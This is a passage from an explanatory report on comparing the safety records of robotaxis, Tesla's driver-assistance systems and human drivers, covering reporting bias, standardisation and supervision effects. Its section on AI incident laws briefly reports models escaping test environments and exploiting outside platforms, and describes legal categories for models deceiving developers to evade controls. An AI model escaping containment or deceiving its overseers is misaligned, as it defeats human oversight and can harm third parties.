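Another remedy is to estimate the crashes that people don't report and add them to the human count. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, did this to compare 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving. Police data gave a human rate of 1.92 injury crashes per million miles. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, police data contain only 68% of them, so the corrected human rate is 1.92 ÷ 0.68, or about 2.8. Waymo's rate was 0.41, which is 79% below the uncorrected human rate and 85% below the corrected one, so the correction doesn't change the conclusion for injuries.

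For crashes of every severity, the correction for unreported crashes is much larger, raising the human rate from 4.68 to 9.67 crashes per million miles. More than half of the corrected rate is an estimate of crashes that police never recorded. The correction assumes that these crashes resemble the minor contacts that companies report, and it applies national reporting rates to individual cities.

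San Francisco's crash data give reason to doubt that last assumption. In the human data that Kusano and colleagues used, injury crashes made up 68% of the police-reported rate in San Francisco and only 30% nationally. San Francisco's crashes may be more harmful, but its police may also record fewer of the minor ones. If the police do record fewer, a national correction would leave the city's human crash rate too low.

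The third option is to bracket the answer by publishing results under both a strict and a loose definition. The IIHS data allow a rough version of this. The last row of this table assumes that police hear about half of human drivers' crashes.

| Waymo incidents counted | Human crashes counted | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 clearly reportable | Police-reported | 0.50 | 4.06 | −88% |
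| 64 reportable or maybe | Police-reported | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| All 372 | All, with the unreported half added | 7.4 | 8.1 | −8% |

In the first two rows, Waymo's crash rate is much lower than the human rate. The last row is inconclusive because a small change in the assumed share of crashes that police learn of reverses the result. If they learn of 60%, the human rate is 6.8 and Waymo's is 10% higher.

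Kusano and colleagues had the same problem. When they counted every crash with damage or injury, three of six comparisons showed a statistically significant reduction for Waymo. They then excluded contacts that changed the speed of both vehicles by less than 1 mile per hour. This removed about half of Waymo's collisions, and all but one of the comparisons then showed a large, significant reduction. For minor crashes, the result depends mostly on the threshold the analyst chooses.

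Bracketing takes little extra work, but the range can be too wide to be useful. If both ends favour the same system, disputes about definitions are unlikely to change the ranking. If they favour different systems, the analyst has to say which kind of incident matters for the decision. For example, a buyer worried about injuries can ignore an inconclusive result about scratched bumpers.

### Looking harder finds more

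Two sides that faithfully follow the same reporting rule will still report different counts if one notices more events. Kusano and colleagues write that robotaxi companies discover almost every contact through their vehicles' many sensors and their own procedures. A human driver may not feel a light touch in a parking lot, or may not stop to look.

Data on human drivers show how large the effect could be. In San Francisco, police reports give a rate of 5.86 crashed vehicles per million miles. Researchers who put recording equipment in a San Francisco fleet used mostly for ride-hailing found a rate of 64.9, eleven times as high. Ride-hailing drivers may crash more than average, but much of the gap is probably minor contacts that never reach the police. A robotaxi with 20 recorded contacts per million miles would look more than three times as dangerous as human drivers if compared with the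 police rate, but less than a third as dangerous if compared with the rate from the recorders.

The problem also arises between two AI systems. Waymo's 736-incident sample share was 488 and Cruise's was 141, so Waymo had 3.5 times as many. Among the crashes that a reasonable person would report, Waymo had only 1.8 times as many, 89 against 50. Perhaps Cruise's crashes were more severe, or perhaps Waymo found and filed more of its trivial ones. The counts cannot separate these explanations. (They cannot show which company crashed more often, either, because Cruise's mileage is missing.)

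For software, an analyst can sometimes correct for detection effort directly. Suppose two coding agents each take 40 forbidden actions in 100,000 tasks. One firm reviews every log and finds all 40. The other reviews a random tenth of its logs and finds 4. The second agent looks ten times as safe if the analyst divides by tasks performed, but dividing by tasks reviewed gives both agents the same rate of 4 in 10,000.

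Comparing firms by reviewing a sample of each one's tasks works only if the samples are representative and both reviews are equally good at detecting the counted events. If one firm uses a better detector, an independent evaluator would need to run the same detector over both sets of logs. Otherwise, a firm that improves its monitoring will seem to have made its agent more dangerous.

### What AI developers must report by law

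Outside driving, duties to report AI incidents are newer and cover much rarer events. California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with the largest amounts of computing power. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
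- a catastrophic risk, such as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, results in actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent threat, the developer must instead report it to law enforcement within 24 hours, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

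California may soon expand its incident reporting requirements. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a September 2026 executive order that directed state agencies to draft recommendations on wider incident reporting and other matters. The state published the recommendations in November, but they would need further action to become binding. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) supports them by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

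Those escapes also show how high the present reporting threshold is. If nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer, an escape may fall outside all four categories, so a developer could have several and still correctly report none. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They say in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have frameworks inspired by SB 53.

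The European Union's AI Act has different reporting rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in critical infrastructure, will have to report them to national authorities from December 2027 at the earliest. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unlawfully discriminates could therefore cause a reportable incident in Europe but not under SB 53, so adding the two sets of reports together would mix different kinds of events.

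Neither law was written to produce safety rankings. California's legislature wanted reports so that the government could monitor and respond to emerging threats, and one detailed warning is more useful for that than a consistent series of counts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven ways in which AI reporting systems can differ, including their goal, who reports, which incidents count and how the authorities enforce the rules, but the list doesn't include exposure.

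Outsiders will also see little of what developers file in California. SB 53 exempts the incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual reports by January 1, 2027. These will be anonymised, according to another law firm's summary, Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Readers may therefore learn how many incidents there were but not whose models caused them.

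Even with the names attached, the counts would not include any measure of exposure. A developer that reports no incidents may have safer models, or its models may have done less work. It may also have checked fewer of its logs, or taken a narrower view of what "materially increases" catastrophic risk.

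## Matching the conditions in which the systems worked

Even when two records count the same events over the same unit of exposure, one system may have driven on easier roads. For example, system A may drive mostly on freeways and system B mostly in cities.

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes per million freeway miles | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Crashes per million city miles | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Share of miles on freeways | 90% | 10% |
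| Crashes per million miles overall | 1.4 | 3.68 |

A's overall rate is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 1.4, and B's is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.68. B looks more than two and a half times as dangerous, yet it crashes 20% less often than A on each kind of road. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

An insurer estimating how many crashes A's fleet will have next year on the same routes should still use A's overall rate of 1.4, but a city choosing a system for its own streets should not use the overall rates.

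### Standardising, stratifying, matching and reweighting

*Direct standardisation* recomputes both rates as if the two systems had faced the same mix of conditions:

standardised rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ is the system's own incident rate in the first condition, and w₁ is that condition's share of exposure in a reference mix. The shares add up to 1 and are the same for both systems. With an even mix of freeway and city miles, A's standardised rate is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 5.0 = 3.0 and B's is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.4.

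The reference mix should depend on the decision being made. In this example the choice of mix doesn't affect the ranking, because B leads by 20% everywhere. But suppose a third system, C, has 0.6 crashes per million miles on freeways and 5.0 in cities. C is safer than B only if more than five-sixths of the driving is on freeways. Analysts should therefore choose the mix, like the time period, before they see the rates.

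Analysts can match conditions in three main ways. The first, *stratifying*, means comparing the systems separately within each condition, or stratum. It hides less detail than the other two, but it soon leaves too little data in each stratum. Two road types, three times of day and four kinds of weather make 24 strata, and many of them will contain no crashes.

*Matching* means pairing each part of one system's exposure with a similar part of the other's, such as trips on the same streets at the same hour, and discarding any part that has no match.

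*Reweighting* keeps all the exposure but counts some of it more heavily. To give A an even mix, an analyst weights each city mile by 5 and each freeway mile by 5/9, which produces the same 3.0 as the formula. The drawback is that a tenth of A's record now carries half the weight. If A drove a million miles, its city rate is based on 100,000 miles, over which the expected number of crashes is 0.5.

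### An early case: Tesla's Autopilot

Between 2018 and 2021, Tesla published quarterly figures on how far its cars travelled between crashes. The crash rate with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was on average 43% lower than when people drove with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) asked how much of that gap was due to differences in the roads driven.

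Tesla didn't publish crashes by road type, so Goodall used figures from two other studies. The first followed 28 cars, nearly all Teslas. Roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, accounted for 93% of the miles driven on Autopilot but only 30% of the other miles. The second study recorded 3,500 US drivers in their own cars and found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

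In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is its freeway rate, and its rate on other roads is 2.01 times as high, then 0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9. That makes f about 22.3 and the rate on other roads about 44.9. In the national study, 28% of driving was on freeways. With that mix, Autopilot's rate becomes 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or 38.6. The same steps raise the rate for driving without Autopilot from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter therefore shrinks from 51% to 22%.

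Over all eleven quarters, the average advantage fell from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot came out slightly worse.

Even the 10% is uncertain, because it depends on the borrowed ratio of 2.01. If Tesla drivers crashed 2.3 times as often off freeways as on them, Autopilot's average advantage would disappear. That ratio is quite plausible. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) compared human injury-crash rates on surface streets and freeways in five US urban areas, and found ratios from 1.7 to 2.8. Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag or other active restraint, so its ratios may differ from theirs. At a ratio of 1.7, Autopilot would be about 19% better than driving without it, and at 2.8 about 14% worse.

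Matching by road type also misses differences in risk on the same road. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which are riskier than cruising in a lane. Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, but this only partly corrects the problem.

Goodall also adjusted for drivers' ages. In a survey of Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were aged 16 to 24, compared with 12% of US licensed drivers, and drivers that age crash about twice as often as average. Adjusting Tesla's reported crash rates to match the national mix of ages raised them by about 11%. This adjustment matters for comparing Teslas with the general public, but Goodall couldn't complete that comparison because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

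### How Waymo builds its human benchmarks

Waymo has much better data. Its human benchmarks use the police crash records and mileage estimates that Scanlon and colleagues assembled for 2022, narrowed in three ways to resemble robotaxi driving.

Waymo's robotaxis are passenger cars, so Scanlon and colleagues removed heavy trucks and motorcycles from the human crash data, which raised the national rate of police-reported crashes by 4%. Removing freeways raised it by another 19%, though the effect ranged from 10% in Maricopa County to 33% in San Francisco. Finally, they used only the counties where robotaxis operate. These steps mostly raise the human rate and so make Waymo look better, but they are right for a fleet of passenger cars on city streets.

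The comparison matched only three factors because the mileage data wasn't detailed enough to match more. Calculating a crash rate for rain, for example, requires the number of miles people drive in the rain. Police reports give the hour and the weather of a crash, but the state mileage figures were broken down only by county and road type, and the share driven by passenger vehicles had to come from federal tables.

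Crash rates still vary within a county. In October 2024 Waymo therefore added a reweighting step developed in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024). It divides the map into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. The county rate is then 3, but if Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.

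In practice the change seems to be smaller. Waymo's current benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, 15% above the 2022 county figure of 5.82. The current benchmarks are 8% higher in Phoenix and 10% higher in Los Angeles. Reweighting probably explains much of the increase, although other updates may contribute. With the older San Francisco figure, Waymo's reduction there would be 89% instead of 90%.

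Choosing the right county matters far more. Scanlon and colleagues studied five urban areas and found that human drivers on freeways have 2.4 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. Different reporting habits could explain some of this gap, but the rate of crashes with an airbag deployment, which all the states define the same way, also differs by a factor of 2.9. They give the example of an automated system that has 15 fatal crashes per billion freeway miles in Phoenix. It would look about average compared with Atlanta's drivers, but it would be at least three times as dangerous as Phoenix's drivers.

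### Waymo's results

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues applied these benchmarks to 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

The latest figures, on Waymo's safety data hub, run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million driverless miles.

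| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

(The counts follow from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from treating Waymo's counts as subject to chance and the human rates as exact.)

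The intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark. For example, the human injury rate includes the correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is outside the interval.

By city, the injury figures are:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
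| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human rate of 3.77 in the last row was calculated by direct standardisation, which weights each city's human rate by that city's share of Waymo's miles (34% for Phoenix, 30% for San Francisco and so on). It is the rate expected if average local drivers had driven those miles. Comparing Waymo with the 2022 national rate for surface streets, 1.76 with the same correction for unreported crashes, would understate the reduction, giving 62% instead of 82%.

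Waymo's cars are also newer than most cars on the road, and newer cars tend to have better safety features. To allow for this, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's liability claims over about 25 million miles with those of two groups of human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

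Other researchers have tried to match the kind of work. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human Uber drivers, who carry similar passengers around the same city. These drivers are a closer match than the general public in some respects. But Scanlon and colleagues object that California doesn't standardise how ride-hailing companies report crashes, so the Uber figures probably miss many minor ones, which makes the crash counts less comparable.

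### Waymo's analysis of its own data

Waymo's own employees wrote the 2022 benchmarks. The company also supplies its own mileage and decides which outcomes to display. Release notes from Waymo (2025) show that it removed police-reported crashes from the hub's main page in June 2025, and that three months later it announced that it would end its comparison of all crashes with any damage or injury. It gave a sensible reason each time: California's records omit many crashes without injuries, and the amended Standing General Order now covers minor crashes unevenly. But Waymo has an interest in the result, and its advantage had been least clear in minor crashes.

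In Waymo's favour, outsiders can check most of the work. The hub's files list each crash with its federal report number. They also give the miles driven in each city, and the human crashes, human miles and Waymo miles in each map cell. A sceptic can rerun the reweighting or leave it out. The law requires Waymo to file the crash reports. The police-reported results are still available to download.

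The independent IIHS study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, by 68%. Both analyses used Waymo's mileage figure, so both results depend on its accuracy. But if Waymo's injury-crash rate were actually the same as the human rate, the company would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction. Waymo's interest in the result is therefore good reason to doubt the exact percentages, but little reason to doubt that its injury-crash rate is lower than that of human drivers.

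### Conditions nobody measured

Matching can only remove differences that appear in the data. Waymo can't adjust its benchmarks for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Time of day could have a large effect. *High resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks*, a Waymo study of 50 US urban areas, found that the human rate of fatal crashes was 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as during the day on weekdays.

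Suppose people do 5% of their driving on weekend nights, a robotaxi fleet does 15%, and all other hours are equally safe. The fair benchmark for fatal crashes would then be 41% higher than one that ignores when the driving happens, so leaving out the adjustment would make the robotaxis look worse than they are. If a fleet stayed in its depot during storms, an unadjusted comparison would make it look better than it is, because the human benchmark includes people who drove through them.

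### Conditions only one system has faced

If A had never driven in a city, it would have no city rate to put into the formula, and no choice of weights could supply one. An analyst could compare A and B only on freeways.

Matching conditions is seldom a problem when an AI system is compared with human drivers, because people drive almost everywhere, but two AI systems may have no roads in common. Comparing each system with its local human drivers, and then comparing the two reductions, can mislead. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 71% below the human rate in Phoenix and 90% below it in San Francisco, which gives rate ratios of 0.29 and 0.10. If those figures belonged to two companies, the second would look almost three times as safe as the first.

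The difference arises because Waymo's own rate hardly varies between the two cities, while the human rate more than triples. Perhaps whatever makes San Francisco hard for human drivers, such as busy intersections, affects Waymo's cars much less. Perhaps police also record injuries more fully in one city than in the other. In either case, dividing by the human rate doesn't correctly adjust for the difficulty of driving in each city.

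### Claims about new places

A company entering a new city has a human benchmark there but no record of its own. One way to predict its crash rate is to assume that it will be the same percentage below the human benchmark as in the company's existing cities. Another is to assume that the crash rate itself will be the same as in those cities.

An analyst can test both methods by using Waymo's results in its other four cities to predict its results in Phoenix. In those four cities, Waymo had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The first method applies that reduction to the human rate in Phoenix and predicts 0.30 injury crashes per million miles. The second assumes that Waymo's rate in the four cities, 0.73, also holds in Phoenix. The actual rate was 0.56. Both methods correctly predict that Waymo would have a lower injury crash rate than local drivers, but the first underestimates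 Waymo's rate by almost half.

These cities also have much in common, including almost no snow. Human drivers' crash risk varies much more across the country. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. With the right mileage data, researchers could calculate a human benchmark for Boston in January, but Waymo's results in Phoenix and Los Angeles provide little evidence of how its cars would handle the ice.

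Moving to a new type of road raises the same problem. On surface streets, Waymo's largest gains are at intersections, where it has 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For rear-end collisions, the reduction is 48%. Freeways have no intersections, and rear-end collisions make up about half of the police-reported crashes there. If Waymo's reduction for each crash type stayed the same and only the mix of crashes changed to that of a typical freeway, its overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 63%. The actual reduction could be higher or lower by an unknown amount, since avoiding a rear-end collision at 65 miles per hour is a different task from avoiding one at 25.

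## Separating the system's errors from what its supervisor prevents

Two systems that drive the same streets at the same hours can have very different safety records because only one has a person ready to take over. How much that person can do depends mostly on where they are.

| Supervisor | What they can do | Where they work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2 driver | Brake or steer at any moment, if they are paying attention | Privately owned cars |
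| Test driver | The same, but with training and a job that consists of watching | Level 4 cars in testing |
| Monitor in the passenger seat | Usually stop the car, but not steer it | Some early robotaxi services, such as Tesla's in Austin |
| Remote assistant | Advise a car that is stuck or unsure, rarely in time to prevent a sudden crash | Driverless fleets |
| Nobody | Nothing | Driverless trips with no remote help |

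### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose that companies report every crash and that supervisors never cause one. The formula from the first section then shrinks to:

observed rate = e × (1 − c)

A supervised record supplies only the observed rate, and many pairs of e and c fit it. If the observed rate is 2 crashes per million miles, the possibilities include:

| Catch rate (c) | Unsupervised rate (e), per million miles |
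| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 200 |

Another hundred million miles of supervised driving would give a more precise estimate of the observed rate of 2, but it wouldn't make any row of the table more or less plausible. The uncertainty is greater when comparing two systems. If both have an observed rate of 2, and we know only that each system's drivers prevent between 90% and 99% of would-be crashes, then without supervision the first system could be anywhere from a tenth as dangerous to ten times as dangerous as the second.

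As long as supervisors prevent more crashes than they cause, the observed rate is a lower bound on e. Learning more about e requires information about the moments when the supervisor stepped in, or about driving with no supervisor.

### Counting interventions

The simplest extra information is the number of times the supervisor took over. If every takeover prevented exactly one crash, e would equal the crash rate plus the takeover rate. That sum is therefore the upper limit on e. Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles in California in 2018, or about 91 per million miles. A car with 91 takeovers and 2 crashes per million miles would have an unsupervised crash rate between 2 and 93.

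That range is too wide to be much use, because most takeovers don't prevent a crash. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, includes results from tests of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's most capable Level 2 system. Trained drivers took cars running the system around fixed routes in six European cities. Tesla scored how the system handled each traffic light, crosswalk and so on, and failed it if the driver had to step in to keep the drive safe or legal. The system failed 2,267 of about 233,000 tests, or roughly one failure every six miles on routes chosen to be difficult. Those failures include 95 of the 1,329 tests of staying out of bus lanes, and few of those takeovers can have prevented a crash.

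Tesla also reports no "safety-critical events" in these tests. But trained drivers were there to step in, so the result is for the system and driver together.

### Simulating what would have happened

A better method is to work out which takeovers mattered. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with test drivers at the wheel. For each takeover, they used the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from that moment to simulate what its software would have done next. They simulated the software version the car was running at the time, because Waymo had used these same events to improve later versions.

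If the car's simulated path crossed another road user's recorded path, a further simulation allowed that person to react. This step avoids false alarms. Suppose a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't crossing and speeds up again, so the driver behind never needs to brake. If a simulation keeps the Waymo slowing but replays the following car's recorded motion, the two cars collide, although a real driver would probably have braked in time.

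In simulation, 27 disengagements, less than 0.1% of the total, led to contact. The cars also had 19 real contacts with a test driver on board, including one in which a pedestrian walked into a stationary car. The drivers therefore prevented 27 of 46 contacts, a catch rate of 59%. The observed rate was 3.1 contacts per million miles, and the estimated rate without supervision was 7.5.

The catch rate varied enormously by type of crash:

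| Type of contact | Happened | Avoided or made milder by the test driver | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rear-end | 13 | 2 | 13% |
| Angled, as when one car turns across another | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Other | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| All | 17 | 29 | 63% |

(The total is 63% here because the middle column of counts includes two real contacts that would have been worse if the driver hadn't taken over.)

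In all 13 rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, often while the Waymo was stopped. A test driver can do very little to prevent that, but an alert one can react to a car cutting across the road ahead. So two systems with the same unsupervised rate can have very different supervised records if one of them mostly gets into situations that a person can anticipate.

The 59% catch rate is reliable only if the simulation is right almost every time. If 27 contacts are fewer than 0.1% of disengagements, there were more than 27,000 disengagements. If the simulation wrongly cleared one in every thousand, it would have missed at least another 27 contacts, which would raise the catch rate to 74% and the unsupervised rate to 12 per million miles.

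The results also depend on assumptions about other people. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. Schwall and colleagues assumed that its driver was impaired or exhausted and would have kept going, so the simulation ended with the car hitting a stationary Waymo at 29 miles per hour. If they had assumed that the driver would swerve, the simulation would have shown a near miss. Waymo's own models of human reactions give a single response to each situation, although real reaction times vary. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive, which seems fair.

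Waymo still relied on these estimates. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company compares the simulated collision rates with human benchmarks and uses closed-course tests to check assumptions such as how hard the car can brake. The paper adds that neither simulation nor real driving alone is enough to decide that a car is ready.

Driverless miles offer a check on the simulation. At 7.5 contacts per million miles, Waymo would have expected about 0.5 contacts in the 65,000 driverless miles that Schwall and colleagues also covered, and it had one. That is consistent with the estimate but also with many others, and Schwall and colleagues had extended the driverless period to September 2020 to include this collision. In the later data that Teoh and colleagues analysed, Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4 reported incidents per million miles.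 The closeness of the two rates must be partly luck, because the cities, the software and the definition of an incident had all changed.

### Comparing miles with and without a supervisor

Using driverless miles this way requires keeping them separate from supervised ones. In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Adding its 25 supervised crashes without adding the supervised miles would give 1.78, which is 39% too high. The supervised rate is unknown because companies don't have to publish their supervised miles.

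If a company did publish both, an analyst could calculate the catch rate directly:

c = 1 − (supervised rate ÷ driverless rate)

A fleet with 2 crashes per million supervised miles and 6 per million driverless miles would have a catch rate of 0.67, provided that the car, the software and the streets were the same in both periods. But companies remove the drivers once the software has improved, and they start where driving is easiest. If the first driverless streets were easy enough to lower the driverless rate from 6 to 4, the analyst would get a catch rate of 0.5.

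California now requires companies to test vehicles with a safety driver and then without one, but the minimum mileage is far too small for comparing crash rates between the two stages. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an ordinary-sized vehicle must complete 50,000 miles in each stage before it can enter commercial service. At 4 crashes per million miles, each stage would have 0.2 crashes on average.

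If a company randomly chose which trips carry a test driver, the trips with and without one would on average have the same roads, weather and software. This is ethical only once there are good grounds for thinking the car is safe without a driver, by which time the answer matters less. It also can't be done with a Level 2 car, which needs its driver. Researchers could still randomise the quality of supervision, for example by giving some drivers more frequent attention warnings. That would show whether attention prevents crashes, but not how many crashes there would be with nobody watching.

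### Why California's disengagement counts failed as a ranking

For more than a decade, the main public figures on interventions were California's annual disengagement reports. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a company had to report a disengagement when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control.

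People soon used the reports to rank the companies. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that Waymo's test cars had averaged 5,596 miles between disengagements over the previous year, and called Cruise, at 1,214 miles, the "next closest contender". In 2019 Waymo used a chart to show its falling disengagement rate. A year later it said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities, according to Claims Journal (2020). Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, although Cruise's figure had just improved by 134%. A company's criticism of a metric is more convincing when the company is doing well on it than after a bad year.

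Differences in intervention policy distort the count of takeovers, as do the differences in routes that Lin and colleagues criticise. Suppose two companies have identical cars. In every million miles, each car gets into 200 situations with a 5% chance of a crash if the driver doesn't take over, and 20 with a 50% chance. Company A tells its test drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, so they take over all 220 times. Company B's drivers wait until a crash looks likely and take over only 20 times.

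| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagements per million miles | 220 | 20 |
| Crashes per million miles | 0 | 10 |
| Unsupervised crash rate | 20 | 20 |

(The example assumes that every takeover succeeds.)

Company B's cars are no better than Company A's, and its testing is much more dangerous, but a disengagement ranking makes B look eleven times as good. Such a ranking also gives companies a reason to tell their drivers to wait before taking over.

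Companies could interpret the rule differently too, since somebody had to judge whether safety had "required" the takeover. The blog post *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things. The reports also left out a great deal of driving, including testing outside the state, testing on private roads and all driving under commercial deployment permits. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists these exclusions and says the reports were never designed for comparing companies.

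California abolished the reports in April 2026. Companies must now report their mileage, each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, and each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure. During testing they must also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

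A fixed physical threshold is clearly better than someone's opinion of what safety required. But if a car drives badly without malfunctioning, a takeover no longer seems to be reportable unless it involves hard braking. The new figures should be easier to compare, though they will probably show less about what test drivers prevent.

### Deciding whose crash it was

In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. A rounding error had shut down its automated driving system less than 2.5 seconds earlier. A rule that counted only crashes with the system on at impact would have left this one out of the system's record, although the shutdown caused it.

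Regulators and companies therefore use a time window, 30 seconds in the Standing General Order and five seconds in Tesla's safety figures. NHTSA also counts an attempt to turn the system on during its 30-second window, even if the system did not turn on. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30.

| Time between the driver taking over and the crash | NHTSA's window | Tesla's window |
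| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | System's record | System's record |
| 15 seconds | System's record | Driver's record |
| 45 seconds | Not counted | Driver's record |

The same crash can therefore appear in the federal database as a Level 2 crash and in Tesla's figures as a manual one.

A short window can miss crashes that began with the system's error. If the system moves into the wrong lane and the driver hits another car ten seconds later while trying to get back, Tesla's rule assigns the crash to manual driving. A long window can attribute the driver's own mistakes to the system, such as running a red light 20 seconds after switching it off at the end of a freeway.

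NHTSA is looking for defects and can investigate each case, so including too many crashes does little harm. The extra crashes are more of a problem when calculating a rate, because the miles in which they happened are missing from the denominator. If drivers switch the system off every 10 miles and then travel at 30 miles per hour, a 30-second window covers only an extra quarter of a mile, or 2.5%. But Goodall notes that drivers often switch Autopilot off just before riskier manoeuvres, so that quarter of a mile could contain more than its share of crashes.

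No window establishes what caused a crash. If companies published the number of seconds between the system's last use and each impact, anyone could recalculate the rates with a window of 5, 10 or 30 seconds and see whether the ranking changes.

### What Tesla's supervised-driving figures can support

The *Article 39* dashboard contains the most detailed data yet on a Level 2 system. Tesla published it in September 2026 to support its application for EU-wide approval, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*. It compares Full Self-Driving (Supervised) with people driving Teslas themselves with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. These are the figures for North America from January to October 2025, counting collisions that set off an airbag or similar restraint:

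| Road type | Supervised system, per million miles | Manual driving, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highways | 0.12 | 0.21 | −45% |
| Arterial roads | 0.14 | 0.46 | −69% |
| Urban collector roads | 0.38 | 0.76 | −50% |
| Local streets | 0.60 | 1.00 | −40% |
| All roads, unadjusted | 0.20 | 0.51 | −61% |
| All roads, with the supervised system's mix | 0.20 | 0.39 | −49% |

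The last row applies the direct standardisation described in the previous section. Drivers did 63% of their supervised-system miles on highways, compared with 46% of their manual miles. This difference accounts for part of the raw 61% gap. A gap of 49% remains, far more than the 10% that Goodall found for Autopilot after a similar adjustment.

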